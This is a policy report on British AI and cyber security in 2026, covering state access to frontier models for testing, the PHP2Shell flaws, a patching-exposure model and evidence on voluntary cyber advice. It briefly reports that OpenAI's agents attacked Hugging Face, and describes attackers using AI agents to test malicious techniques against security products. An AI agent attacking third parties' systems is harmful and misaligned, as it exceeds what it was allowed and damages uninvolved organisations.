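American tests could fill part of the gap, but the US government has become less open about its results. In June officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the administration put the executive order into effect, according to unnamed people quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing models internally. The halt evidently had exceptions, since CAISI published assessments of two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3,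 later in the year. British ministers might get the American results in private, but they couldn't show companies the evidence behind a warning.

AISI could also wait for open-weight models with similar abilities, which it can download without anyone's permission. It has estimated that these models trail the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tests. But attackers can download them too, so companies would have no time to act on AISI's warning before attackers had the models.

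Private evaluators are another possible source of information about models. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire that give them access to some of its unreleased models, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The four will mainly study whether OpenAI's models behave as intended and whether the company would notice if they didn't, but a company deciding how fast to patch needs to know how well a model attacks networks like its own. OpenAI also chose the evaluators and can limit what they see.

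Much of the government's advice doesn't depend on the institutes' access to models. For example, the advice to patch internet-facing systems promptly applies whether the latest model completes three in ten attacks or six in ten. Access matters most when a result changes how urgent the advice is, as the Zero Energy result did.

### CAISI and the European Commission

CAISI has no general legal right to models either. Its access began with voluntary agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024, which NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes. But the companies have a strong reason to cooperate, because CAISI is part of the US government, which can stop them from exporting their models.

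| Body | How it gets a model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | The developer agrees | The developer or the US government can say no |
| CAISI | The developer agrees, knowing that the US government can restrict its exports | The White House can influence what it tests and publishes |
| European Commission | It can demand access under the AI Act | The Act probably doesn't cover models that nobody offers in the EU |

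CAISI is not strong, despite the advantage of being in the United States. By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence but had no permanent head, according to an Associated Press report in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Two former officials said its staff had to report informally to a White House office, which critics fear could lead to altered or suppressed findings. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and the British government committed £120 million over four years to AISI in October, as Martin reported.

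The European Commission's powers under the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to check whether the developer is complying if the documents it has supplied aren't enough. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

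These powers would probably not have secured access to Mythos 5.1, because the Act applies to models that developers put on the EU market, and Anthropic offered this one only to American organisations. The EU agency ENISA began testing the older Mythos 5 in September, but it got the model through months of talks. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported that ENISA had no access to Mythos 5.1.

### Whether Britain should have a legal right of access

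Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued after the Mythos 5.1 refusal that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan in a letter of 4 September whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

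Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records the government's earlier position that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use". That makes sense for a hospital's diagnostic tool, which the health regulator can judge where doctors use it. It doesn't help with a model that can attack networks, because the government needs to know about the danger before anyone uses the model. Narayan said in October that ministers would "legislate wherever necessary", but AISI's access to models is still voluntary.

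The main worry about compulsion is that developers would cooperate less. A law can require a company to hand over a model, but it can't easily require engineers to talk to testers every day or point them towards the weakest safeguard. A company that expects testers to act like inspectors might share the minimum, have its lawyers check every message, and launch later in Britain. These risks are plausible, but there's little evidence for them yet. Anthropic gave ENISA a model a month after the Commission gained its powers, so the prospect of compulsion didn't end that company's cooperation with the EU, though ENISA doesn't enforce the Act.

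The more serious problem is that a British law couldn't overrule an American one. If the Commerce Department again barred foreigners from using a model, Anthropic would have to break either American or British law, and it would almost certainly obey its own government. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expects such conflicts to continue because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". Oxford researchers had given Parliament a similar warning in July, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*.

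A legal right to access would therefore be most useful against a developer that sells in Britain but prefers not to be tested. Parliament could limit the right to that case by requiring developers to give AISI a model some weeks before offering it to British customers, and let developers and AISI agree on whether to share classifier scores and other details. Such a rule wouldn't have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1. For models that the US government holds back, Britain has to rely on diplomacy and on having testers good enough that the Americans want their results.

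## Whether the recommended basics stop attacks that use AI-found flaws

British officials say companies can resist AI-driven attacks mostly by taking security measures that are long overdue. In November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to make better use of existing tools and standards, which it said work against both conventional and AI-powered attacks, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. New Zealand's NCSC had written in April that "the best line of defence remains effective security controls", even as models find new flaws.

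The evidence supports the claim that the recommended basics stop most attacks in which criminals use AI, because those attacks still depend on weak passwords, deception and flaws that already have patches. The evidence is much weaker for attacks on a flaw that an AI model has just found. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, argues that AI lets attackers find old flaws at a much greater scale but hasn't created new ways to attack companies. That may be true, but a familiar kind of attack can still succeed against a company that has installed every available patch.

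### Which stage of an attack each control blocks

An attacker usually has to reach a system, get into it, and take over more accounts or machines before doing damage such as stealing data or locking files. The five controls in Cyber Essentials work at different stages of an attack.

| Control | Stage it mainly blocks | Against a flaw that has a patch | Against a flaw that has no patch yet |
|---|---|---|---|
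| Firewalls | Reaching the system | Stop the attack if outsiders don't need the service | The same, but no help for a public website |
| Secure configuration | Reaching the system and getting in | Stops the attack if the company has removed the flawed software | The same, but no help if the company needs the software |
| Security update management | Getting in | Stops the attack if the company installs the patch in time | No help |
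| User access control | Getting in with a stolen password, and taking over more accounts | Little help if the attack needs no login, but may limit the damage | The same |
| Malware protection | Running malicious programs after getting in | May catch the attacker's tools | The same |

An online shop could pass its Cyber Essentials assessment and still be unable to stop an attacker who uses a zero-day in its web software. There is no patch to install. The firewall has to let customers' requests through, so it lets the attacker's request through too. Two-step login doesn't help if the flaw lets the attacker skip the login page.

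A business could still limit the damage from such an attack by dividing up its network and watching for intruders, as the NCSC recommends, but neither measure is among the five controls.

Installing every patch won't keep out an attacker who logs in with a stolen password, but requiring a second proof of identity often will. A company therefore can't judge "the basics" as a single defence, because the best control depends on how the attacker gets in.

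### Evidence that the basics prevent most attacks

The NCSC helped with 337 incidents in the year to August 2026. Most successful attacks used known flaws, weak login details or deception, according to techUK. Even state-linked attackers often got in through flaws that the victim could have patched. The NCSC saw attackers use AI in real attacks, but this had not made a new class of attack possible. A government survey published in May found that phishing was the most common attack on British businesses, according to ICAEW's *Phishing most prevalent cyber attack, confirms UK survey* (2026).

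A case from February 2026 closely fits the official view, but it provides little evidence about defending against AI-found flaws because the attacker reportedly relied on stolen passwords. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the case, drawing on industry reports. A low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services to run a widespread attack on devices with weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication, and logged in to several of the devices with details stolen in earlier incidents. Changing the stolen passwords or requiring a second proof of identity would probably have stopped these logins, however much AI helped the attacker.

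GAO lists better use of "fundamental cybersecurity practices" among 16 options for policymakers. It also describes a case that is less reassuring about one of those practices, malware protection. In June, investigators learned of an attacker who had built a laboratory for malicious software, where AI agents searched security research for new techniques, tested them against different security products, and reported which worked. An attacker who can do this cheaply may get past malware protection more often, though GAO gives no figure for how many attacks succeeded as a result.

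AI has also increased the number of companies that one group can attack. According to ITPro, the security company CrowdStrike says a China-linked group, Vapor Panda, used AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in 11 days. Malicious software called LameHug, which Ukrainian authorities linked to a Russian group, used a language model to generate its commands. If more groups work as fast as Vapor Panda, a company with a weak password or an unpatched server can expect attackers to find it sooner, which would make the basics more valuable.

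Incident figures can't show how well the basics would work if every company adopted them. Attackers tend to choose the easiest way in, so they have little reason to use a valuable zero-day on a company with a default password. If more companies fixed their passwords and installed their patches, some attackers would give up and others would switch to harder methods. AI makes that switch easier. The NCSC's figures also stop at the end of August, before the most serious known attacks using AI-found flaws.

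### What the Cyber Essentials figures show

The NCSC (2024) reported that businesses with Cyber Essentials were 92% less likely to claim on their cyber insurance, though the certificate may not have caused the whole difference.

Suppose half of all companies are careful and half are careless, and each year 1% of the careful ones and 10% of the careless ones make an insurance claim. If all the careful companies and none of the careless ones get certified, certified companies will be 90% less likely to claim than uncertified ones, even if they change nothing to get the certificate. Real companies do make changes to meet the requirements, but careful companies are probably also more likely to apply.

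The way companies get insurance may also distort the comparison. Small organisations receive free cover with the certificate, while other companies have to buy it, and those that expect attacks have more reason to do so. If the comparison includes the free policies, part of the gap may come from comparing small, low-risk companies with larger, higher-risk ones.

The UK government's figure of "up to an 80% reduction in incidents" for organisations that required the certificate from third parties is a best case. Because it compares incidents over time, it may also overstate the effect of the requirement. A company is more likely to impose such a rule after a bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway.

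Both figures also rely entirely or largely on experience from before Mythos Preview. They give some reason to think certified companies suffer fewer ordinary attacks, but they don't measure how those companies would cope with many more zero-days. The government says the certificate is a minimum standard that won't provide enough assurance for many suppliers.

### PHP2Shell

The most serious test came in October 2026, when researchers revealed PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. Attackers can exploit both flaws without logging in. The first occurs when PHP runs out of memory, abandons what it is doing and jumps to its clean-up code, which can then treat half-built data as complete. An attacker can use this mistake to run commands on the server by sending a carefully shaped web request (Tom's Hardware, *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals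 bug was known two years ago*, 2026). The second flaw lets a later request use data that PHP should already have discarded.

PHP's maintainers had known about part of the problem for two years, but it seemed too complicated to exploit. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* (2026), citing WIRED, reports that researchers at the security company Calif built working exploits in early August, using both AI and their own expertise. OpenAI and the security company Wiz then found the flaws independently with AI tools. A Wiz researcher said the bug had gone unfixed because no human attacker could use it.

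Amazon's honeypots, decoy systems set up to attract attackers, recorded attempts to exploit the PHP flaws about four days before the public announcement, according to Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*. The technical details and a working attack tool leaked on 20 October. PHP's developers released patches the next day, a day earlier than planned, according to IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempts in the first 45 minutes after the announcement, and then millions.

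The early attempts suggest that attackers were trying to use the flaws as zero-days. Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026) reports that Amazon doesn't know how the attackers learned of the flaws. They may have found them with AI or been told about them. So the case shows attackers using flaws that defenders had found and made exploitable with AI, but it doesn't show that the attackers had used AI to do the same.

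Installing the patch was the only complete fix for the two flaws. Before it existed, none of the five basic controls would have reliably protected a public PHP website. Emergency measures helped more. Cloudflare introduced filters for its customers, including those on free plans, about nine hours before the announcement. The NCSC advised organisations to consider taking a system offline if they couldn't fix it right away, according to Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026). The British government took 32 services offline, largely as a precaution, though an online shop would find it harder to go offline for a few hours.

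Even administrators who acted immediately couldn't always get the patch. One volunteer-run source of PHP updates had none available that day, so its users had to switch to another source or build the software themselves. On 23 October PHP's developers announced a related flaw in fully patched versions, which they planned to fix in the next regular release. A company that had installed every update on the first day would therefore still have had an unfixed flaw two days later, though Cloudflare's filters blocked known attempts to exploit it on sites that used the default settings.

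The known damage was small at first. On 24 October WIRED reported that the PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, had seen no successful attacks. The following week CISA listed both flaws as exploited, and a researcher confirmed that attackers had run code on a honeypot, a decoy system that can be easier to attack than a real company's server. Jamieson O'Reilly of the security company Dvuln saw few known breaches but told Information Age that companies often confirm them weeks or months later. To take control of a server, attackers also had to know the exact version and build of PHP it was running. PHP2Shell is therefore strong evidence that patching can come too late, but weaker evidence that AI-found flaws cause widespread harm.

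The attacks also came faster than those on an earlier PHP flaw in 2024. SC Media's *PHP bug executes RCEs, cryptominers and DDoS attacks* (2024) reported that attackers used that flaw to install cryptocurrency miners within days of its disclosure. Two cases don't establish a trend, and a leak gave attackers a head start in the later one. But the NCSC had already assessed in 2025 that the time between disclosure and exploitation had shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. The 14 days that Cyber Essentials allows businesses to install updates would have been too long for either flaw.

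### How much faster patching helps

A rough calculation from the NCSC's figures for 2025 shows how much a company gains by patching faster. Of the roughly 400 flaws newly listed as exploited that year, about 40 were zero-days and 360 were not. If 5% of each group affects systems that attackers can reach at a particular company, it faces two zero-days and 18 flaws that had a patch before attackers used them.

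Assume also that attackers start using each of the 18 flaws five days after its patch comes out, and each zero-day ten days before its patch. If the company installs every patch after *D* days, its total exposure over a year is:

18 × max(0, *D* − 5) + 2 × (10 + *D*)

The first part is zero if the company patches before attackers have an exploit. The result is in flaw-days, so two flaws open for the same three days count as six. With a 14-day delay, the 18 flaws are each open for nine days, or 162 flaw-days. The two zero-days are each open for 24 days, which adds 48 flaw-days for a total of 210.

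The next table also varies how soon attackers start using patched flaws and how many flaws they exploit. The last three columns are invented scenarios rather than forecasts.

| Patching delay | 400 exploited, 40 as zero-days; exploits after 5 days | 400 exploited, 40 as zero-days; exploits after 1 day | 2,000 exploited, 200 as zero-days; exploits after 1 day | 2,000 exploited, 800 as zero-days; exploits after 1 day |
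|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 530 | 602 | 3,010 | 3,340 |
| 14 days | 210 | 282 | 1,410 | 1,740 |
| 5 days | 30 | 102 | 510 | 840 |
| 1 day | 22 | 22 | 110 | 440 |
| Same day | 20 | 20 | 100 | 400 |

On the 2025 figures, patching after five days instead of 14 removes 180 of the 210 flaw-days. Patching after one day instead of five removes only eight more, because a company that patches after five days already fixes every flaw except the zero-days before attackers use it. The extra speed may not be worth the risk of installing a faulty update without testing it.

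If exploits arrive after one day, a company that patches after 30 days is only slightly worse off than before, but the exposure of one that patches after five days more than triples, from 30 flaw-days to 102. Faster exploits therefore increase exposure most for companies that used to patch quickly enough, and those companies can reduce it a lot by patching after one day instead of five.

Faster patching can't shorten the time before a patch exists, so in the last column a company that installs every patch on the day it comes out still has 400 flaw-days. It could reduce its exposure further by taking systems off the internet. If halving the systems attackers can reach also halves the number of relevant flaws, a company that patches after five days would cut its exposure from 840 flaw-days to 420. That is slightly better than keeping everything online and patching after one day. On the 2025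 figures, faster patching helps more. A company that patches after 14 days would get down to 105 flaw-days by halving its reachable systems, but to 30 by patching after five days.

Exposure depends on how many flaws attackers exploit, and only indirectly on how many are catalogued. If AI doubled the number catalogued from 40,000 a year to 80,000 but attackers still exploited 400, exposure would stay the same, although staff would have twice as many reports to sort through. If attackers instead kept exploiting one flaw in every hundred, they would exploit 800, and exposure would double.

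The model gives every flaw equal weight, which is unrealistic. In its 2025 review, the NCSC attributed 29 incidents to three flaws, in products from Ivanti, Fortinet and Microsoft, as CPO Magazine reported. A company that ran none of those products avoided all three, however slowly it patched. CISA also adds old flaws to its catalogue when attackers start using them, and a company that had patched them years earlier would not have been exposed.

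The days after a patch comes out can be much riskier than the days before it, even for a zero-day. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to exploit the PHP flaws in the ten hours before the announcement, and then tens of thousands in 45 minutes. Fast patching is therefore more useful than the table suggests.

The ten days allowed for each zero-day may be too few. Earlier research by the think tank RAND found that zero-day exploits stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years after someone privately discovered the flaw, according to RUSI, a British defence think tank. Attackers usually had reason to save these exploits for valuable targets, since heavy use makes discovery more likely. AI may shorten the time an exploit stays useful. Three groups found the PHP flaws within a few months, so an attacker who had kept them secret would soon have lost the advantage. A software maker that takes months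 to prepare a fix also can't assume that nobody else will find the same flaw.

### Equipment that can't be updated

Some systems will never get a patch. Tom's Hardware reported that 73% of PHP installations online were running versions that no longer had active support. PHP's developers made an exception and issued fixes for versions 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, but not for anything older. Some operating system suppliers also provide fixes for old versions, so some of that 73% could be patched. But owners first have to know they are running PHP, which can be hidden inside network equipment and other devices.

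The computer forensics expert Hal Pomeranz told Help Net Security that there are "so many embedded installations out there that will never be patched." Phosphorus, which sells security for connected devices and benefits from alarming figures, said in 2025 that 26% of these devices no longer had support from their makers and 70% still used default passwords, according to SC Media's *Botnets driving attacks on PHP servers, IoT devices, cloud gateways*. Old equipment is a problem for the government too. Its Government Cyber Action Plan put legacy technology at around 28% of its estate.

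In the exposure calculation, a single flaw that stays open all year on a forgotten device adds 365 flaw-days. That is more than the 210 flaw-days a company would have on the 2025 figures if it patched everything else within 14 days. The basics help in this case even though the flaw has no patch, because the Cyber Essentials rule on removing or disconnecting unsupported software keeps outside attackers from reaching the device.

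### What the NCSC expects by 2028

RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that in June the NCSC assessed that attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure by 2028. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* reports that in November the NCSC added that criminals were "highly likely" to use AI-powered malware in ransomware attacks on that infrastructure by the same year. The NCSC also expects states such as Russia and China to use AI routinely in their operations. Horne warned of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months.

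These forecasts mostly concern known weaknesses, so they support the advice to fix those weaknesses. But according to techUK, the NCSC's annual review says that people can't find and patch flaws by hand as fast as machines can find them, and that automated fixes can't make up for insecure foundations. The agency's long-term answer is secure design, which companies that use software can choose to buy but can't build themselves.

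How long companies will need more than prompt patching depends on whether the rise in AI-found zero-days is temporary. Jake Williams of the security consultancy Hunter Strategy told WIRED that more long-lived bugs would surface, but that "there's only so much of this low-hanging fruit". If he is right, companies need emergency measures for a few difficult years, after which prompt patching could again cover most of the risk. If better models keep finding flaws that earlier ones missed, companies will have to keep fewer systems online and plan for break-ins for much longer.

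## Whether companies act on advice that nobody enforces

The British government has no direct count of how many companies follow its advice, so it has to rely on indirect signs, such as how many sign a public pledge, buy a certificate or register for alerts.

### Who signed the Pledge

In October 2025, ministers wrote to the chair and chief executive of every company in the FTSE 350, the index of Britain's largest listed companies. The *Cyber Resilience Pledge declaration* (2026) cites that letter as the source of its three actions. Fewer than 15 of the 350 companies had signed the Pledge when it launched, almost nine months after the letter, according to The Record's *UK cyber pledge draws only a handful of top firms*.

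DSIT's *Businesses across Britain sign up to Cyber Resilience Pledge* says "more than 60" businesses had signed at the launch, while The Record counted 70 founding signatories. Both can be right, and DSIT may have written its press release before the last few companies joined. By 6 October the government had added 98 more, according to *Cyber Resilience Pledge* (2026), a log of changes to the official list. Added to The Record's count, that makes about 168.

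Half of those additions came in the first three weeks. Tesco, BT and Whitbread were among them, along with a few other large listed companies, so the FTSE 350 total had probably reached about 20. Most of the additions were small IT and security businesses, some of which sell the services the Pledge encourages other companies to buy.

The government's own suppliers signed at a much higher rate. *Government Launches Cyber Resilience Pledge, Claiming 60+ Signatories* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 20 of the government's 39 "strategic suppliers", which deliver critical public services, had signed by the launch. That is about half, compared with roughly 4% of the FTSE 350. The government had invited these suppliers through a separate charter, and DSIT didn't answer when The Record asked whether signing would affect their chances of winning contracts. A supplier could reasonably suspect that it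 might. But many strategic suppliers are technology companies that already meet most of the Pledge's terms, so pressure from a large customer may explain only part of the difference.

Jamie MacColl of the defence think tank RUSI gave The Record a more charitable explanation for the low turnout. He said most FTSE 350 companies probably meet an equivalent standard already, often through certificates that require many more controls than Cyber Essentials. This is plausible for a bank's own network, but it doesn't explain why the bank wouldn't promise to check its suppliers, which is the part of the Pledge most likely to change anything.

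Signing is also a poor measure of action, because a company can register for alerts and train its board without telling anyone. The *Government Cyber Resilience Pledge Pack* describes industry's response to the October letter as "excellent", but the government hasn't published figures showing what the companies did.

### Certificates and alerts

The NCSC's figures from November 2026 look better. Cyber Essentials certifications rose almost 20% in a year, and Early Warning enrolment rose 52%. Early Warning had also matched more than 50 million events to registered organisations, according to techUK. Registering for its alerts is free and takes little work, which may be why enrolment grew much faster than certification.

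The growth in certificates started from a low base. Muncaster noted that data released in 2025 showed about 35,000 certified organisations among more than five million British businesses. Most of those businesses are one person working alone. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026) uses government data to make a fairer comparison, with only the 1.4 million businesses that have employees. The 46,245 certificates issued in the year to June 2026 are equal to 3.3% of that number. CyberSmart sells certification and signed the Pledge, but it publishes the figures behind its calculations.

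(Other official totals are higher because they add the standard certificate to Cyber Essentials Plus, a version with an independent technical check. Every company with Plus also has the standard certificate, so this counts it twice.)

| Size of business | Number of employees | Share with a certificate, year to June 2025 | Year to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 250 or more | 45.6% | 51.6% |
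| Medium | 50 to 249 | 20.2% | 23.8% |
| Small | 10 to 49 | 6.2% | 7.4% |
| Micro | Under 10 | 1.2% | 1.4% |

These shares are slightly too high, because one organisation can hold several certificates. If the number of certificates kept growing by 20% a year, they would cover half of all businesses with employees in about 15 years.

The number of certificates was already increasing at a similar rate before the ministers' letters, so the letters may not explain the growth. NCSC (2022) reported a 15% rise that year. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* reports a 19% increase in the year to March 2025, which ended six months before the letter to the FTSE 350.

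New certificates are a better test than the total, because almost three-quarters of the certificates issued each year are renewals. The next table uses CyberSmart's published data to compare each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier.

| Quarter | New certificates | Change on a year earlier | Events that may have influenced companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 2,172 | +8% | |
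| October–December 2024 | 2,446 | +15% | |
| January–March 2025 | 2,507 | +12% | |
| April–June 2025 | 2,470 | +7% | Attack on Marks & Spencer |
| July–September 2025 | 3,037 | +40% | Attack on Jaguar Land Rover |
| October–December 2025 | 2,907 | +19% | Ministers' letters to large companies and to small businesses |
| January–March 2026 | 3,271 | +30% | |
| April–June 2026 | 3,187 | +29% | Mythos Preview, the letter on AI and stricter certificate rules |

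The biggest jump in new certificates came in the quarter before ministers sent their letters. The series of attacks on well-known British companies that year probably explains it, though the timing doesn't prove this. New certificates fell slightly in the quarter when the letters went out. Growth stayed well above its earlier rate afterwards, so the letters may have helped to keep up interest that the attacks had created.

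Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* records that ministers also sent a separate letter to small businesses on 24 November 2025, so nobody can separate the effects of the two letters. To measure the letter's effect, the government could have sent it to a random half of the companies first and compared the two groups a few months later. It could still do this with the next letter.

The letter that Kendall and Jarvis published on 15 April 2026 produced no visible jump in certifications by the end of June. Eleven weeks is a short time for a company to fix its systems and pass an assessment, and the stricter rules that took effect on 27 April may have deterred some applicants. The renewal rate fell to 85% that quarter, the lowest in data going back to 2024, but a single quarter is not enough to establish a trend.

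A certificate shows that a company had the controls in place when it was assessed. The government would need to match its list of certificates with incident reports to find out whether certified companies then suffer fewer attacks. When an MP asked for such figures in December 2025, the AI minister replied in *Cybercrime* (Narayan, 2025) that DSIT knows which organisations are certified but holds no data on whether they reported an incident. He pointed instead to the 92% figure for insurance claims.

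### How many businesses have heard the advice

The government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey asks a representative sample of businesses what they know and do about cyber security. The latest edition came out within weeks of the April letter, too early to measure the letter's effect. According to ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'*, the survey found that phishing had hit 38% of businesses and that the share reporting ransomware had fallen from 3% to 1%.

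In the Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025, which predates the government's warnings about AI, only about 12% of businesses had heard of Cyber Essentials. Around a third had a policy of installing security updates within 14 days, down from 43% in 2021. The share with a board member responsible for cyber security fell from 38% to 27% over the same four years. The NCSC had published advice on all of these subjects throughout that period.

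If 12% of businesses know about the certificate and about 3% have it, then roughly a quarter of those that know about it have it. This estimate combines a survey with a count of certificates, so it is imprecise, but it suggests that many small businesses don't follow the advice because they haven't heard of it. A fine alone wouldn't solve that problem, because a business can't comply with a rule it doesn't know about, though a legal duty usually gets more publicity than a blog post.

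### One list, binding for agencies and advisory for companies

The United States has run something close to a test of how advice compares with binding orders. In November 2021, CISA began publishing its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. CISA adds a flaw only if the flaw has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence of an attack, and the owner of an affected system can do something about it. Each entry has a deadline, which a binding directive required federal civilian agencies to meet, usually within two or three weeks for recent flaws. Everyone else got the same list and deadlines as advice.

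Bitsight, which rates organisations' security by scanning them from the internet, examined more than a million organisations in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (2024). The organisations took a median of 174 days to fix flaws on CISA's list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, and 621 days to fix others. They missed CISA's deadlines for about 60% of the listed flaws. Federal agencies were more than 1.5 times as likely as other organisations to meet the deadlines.

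The list itself therefore seems to help companies that have no duty to follow it. Some of the difference between 174 and 621 days would exist without the list, because flaws that attackers are using get more news coverage and vendors push customers harder to fix them. The list still saves a small team from working out which numbered flaws matter most.

The agencies' better record is evidence that compulsion works, but the directive may not be the only cause. CISA also scans federal agencies' systems and tells them what it finds, so an agency may patch faster because of the directive, the scans, or the expectation that someone at CISA will ask about a missed deadline. CISA said in 2023 that agencies fixed listed flaws an average of nine days faster than other flaws, and 36 days faster on systems that faced the internet.

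Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* gives more favourable figures for companies. Organisations took about 55 days after a patch came out to fix half of the listed flaws on their systems, and about 8% were still open after a year. The data comes largely from organisations that already use a tool to check for missing patches, which probably explains why they did better than those in Bitsight's much wider sample. Either way, most organisations outside government were taking months to fix flaws that attackers were known to be using, and exploits for PHP2Shell were available before the patch was.

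An earlier American directive supports the view that mandatory rules work better when somebody checks compliance. In 2015 the Department of Homeland Security gave agencies 30 days to fix any critical flaw that its scans found on their internet-facing systems. GAO, the federal auditor, reported in 2020 that agencies met the deadline for 87% of these flaws by 2017. Compliance then slipped, and officials blamed a government shutdown.

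### Experiments with warnings

Randomised experiments give clearer answers, because researchers decide by chance who gets a warning. The best-known one followed Heartbleed, a flaw announced in April 2014 in OpenSSL, the software that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. An attacker could send a server a short message, overstate its length and ask for it back. The server would fill the gap with whatever was next in its memory, which might include passwords or the keys that protected its traffic.

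Durumeric and colleagues (2014), in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, scanned the internet about three weeks after the Heartbleed flaw was announced and found that many servers were still vulnerable. They looked up the contact addresses for around 150,000 of these machines and randomly split the contacts into two groups. They emailed the first group immediately, explaining the flaw and how to fix it, and waited more than a week before emailing the second. Before they emailed the second group, its patching rate was 26.8%, compared with 39.5% in the first.

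Heartbleed had been front-page news, so the people running these servers had already had three weeks of general warnings. An email about their own machines still increased patching by almost half. This is the strongest evidence that a specific warning can get people to act when publicity hasn't. The effect was limited, though, as most of the people who got the email had still not patched.

Warnings are more effective when they describe the problem in detail. Vasek and Moore (2012), in *Do malware reports expedite cleanup?*, sent notices to the owners and hosts of websites that were spreading malicious software. Within 16 days, 62% of the sites whose owners or hosts received a detailed notice were clean, compared with 45% of the sites for which no notice was sent. A short notice that didn't describe the infection worked no better than sending nothing. Without details, the owner of an infected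 website may not believe a stranger's warning, or may believe it but not know where to look.

In *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of mentioning the law in warnings to website owners. They found thousands of German websites that used Google's visitor-tracking tool without shortening visitors' internet addresses, which exposed the owners to claims under data protection law. Across 4,754 sites, they randomly varied whether the warning came by email or post, who sent it, and whether it described the problem as a privacy issue, a legal compliance issue, or a legal compliance issue that could lead to a fine.

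Of the owners contacted, 56.6% fixed the problem, compared with 9.2% of a control group. The rate was 33.9% for emails from computer scientists about privacy and 76.3% for letters from legal researchers about compliance. Those two groups differed in the medium and the sender as well as the wording, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the mention of the law.

| Experiment | Problem | Fixed after a warning | Fixed without one | Extra fixes per 100 |
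|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasek and Moore | Malicious software on a website | 62% (detailed notice) | 45% | 17 |
| Durumeric and colleagues | Heartbleed | 39.5% | 26.8% | 13 |
| Maass and colleagues | Tracking tool that broke data protection rules | 56.6% | 9.2% | 47 |

The German result probably overstates how well similar government letters about software flaws would work. Website owners could fix the tracking tool by changing a line of code, and the researchers gave them a free tool to check the fix. A factory manager who has to stop production to update a controller has much more reason to put the letter aside.

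The experiment also suggests that advice and law can work together. The researchers had no authority over the owners and couldn't fine them, but their letters worked partly because a law already existed and the owners could imagine someone enforcing it. If Kendall and Jarvis wrote to a design studio about missing patches, they could not mention a penalty, because for most companies there isn't one. Once the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is in force, the NCSC could write to a managed service provider and truthfully say that its regulator may take an interest. A legal duty could therefore make advice more effective even if the regulator fined few companies.

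A US government programme had similar results. In 2023 CISA sent 1,754 warnings to organisations whose internet-facing devices had flaws that ransomware gangs use. In 852 cases, or 49%, the organisation patched the device, took it offline or protected it in some other way. CISA had no control group, so it is unclear how many of these organisations would have acted without a warning. In the Heartbleed experiment, more than a quarter of the group that got no warning acted anyway.

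### A voluntary code that became law

MacColl described British cyber policy as a familiar sequence of consultation, research, a code of practice, perhaps a voluntary pledge, and then regulation. If too few companies sign up, he told The Record, "that gives the government the cause to say regulation is necessary". Britain has gone through the whole sequence for internet-connected devices such as cameras, doorbells and toys.

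In October 2018 the British government published a voluntary code of 13 guidelines for makers of internet-connected consumer devices. The first three asked makers to stop shipping devices with a shared default password, give people a public way to report flaws, and keep the software updated. Ministers hoped that customer demand for safer products would lead makers to adopt the code.

Compliance with the second guideline is the easiest to measure, because anyone can look for a reporting page on a maker's website. The IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, has surveyed several hundred makers each year. About 10% had a public policy for handling reports in 2018, 13% in 2019, 19% in 2020 and about 27% in 2022. This is a poor result for advice that had been available for four years, since publishing an email address and a short policy costs very little.

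Even that slow progress didn't come from advice alone. The government began consulting on a law in May 2019 and confirmed in January 2020 that it intended to legislate, so for most of the period makers knew a legal duty was coming.

Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in 2022, and its security requirements took effect on 29 April 2024. The Act made the first three guidelines legal duties, but weakened the one on updates. Makers must say how long they will provide updates, but they can choose the period. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

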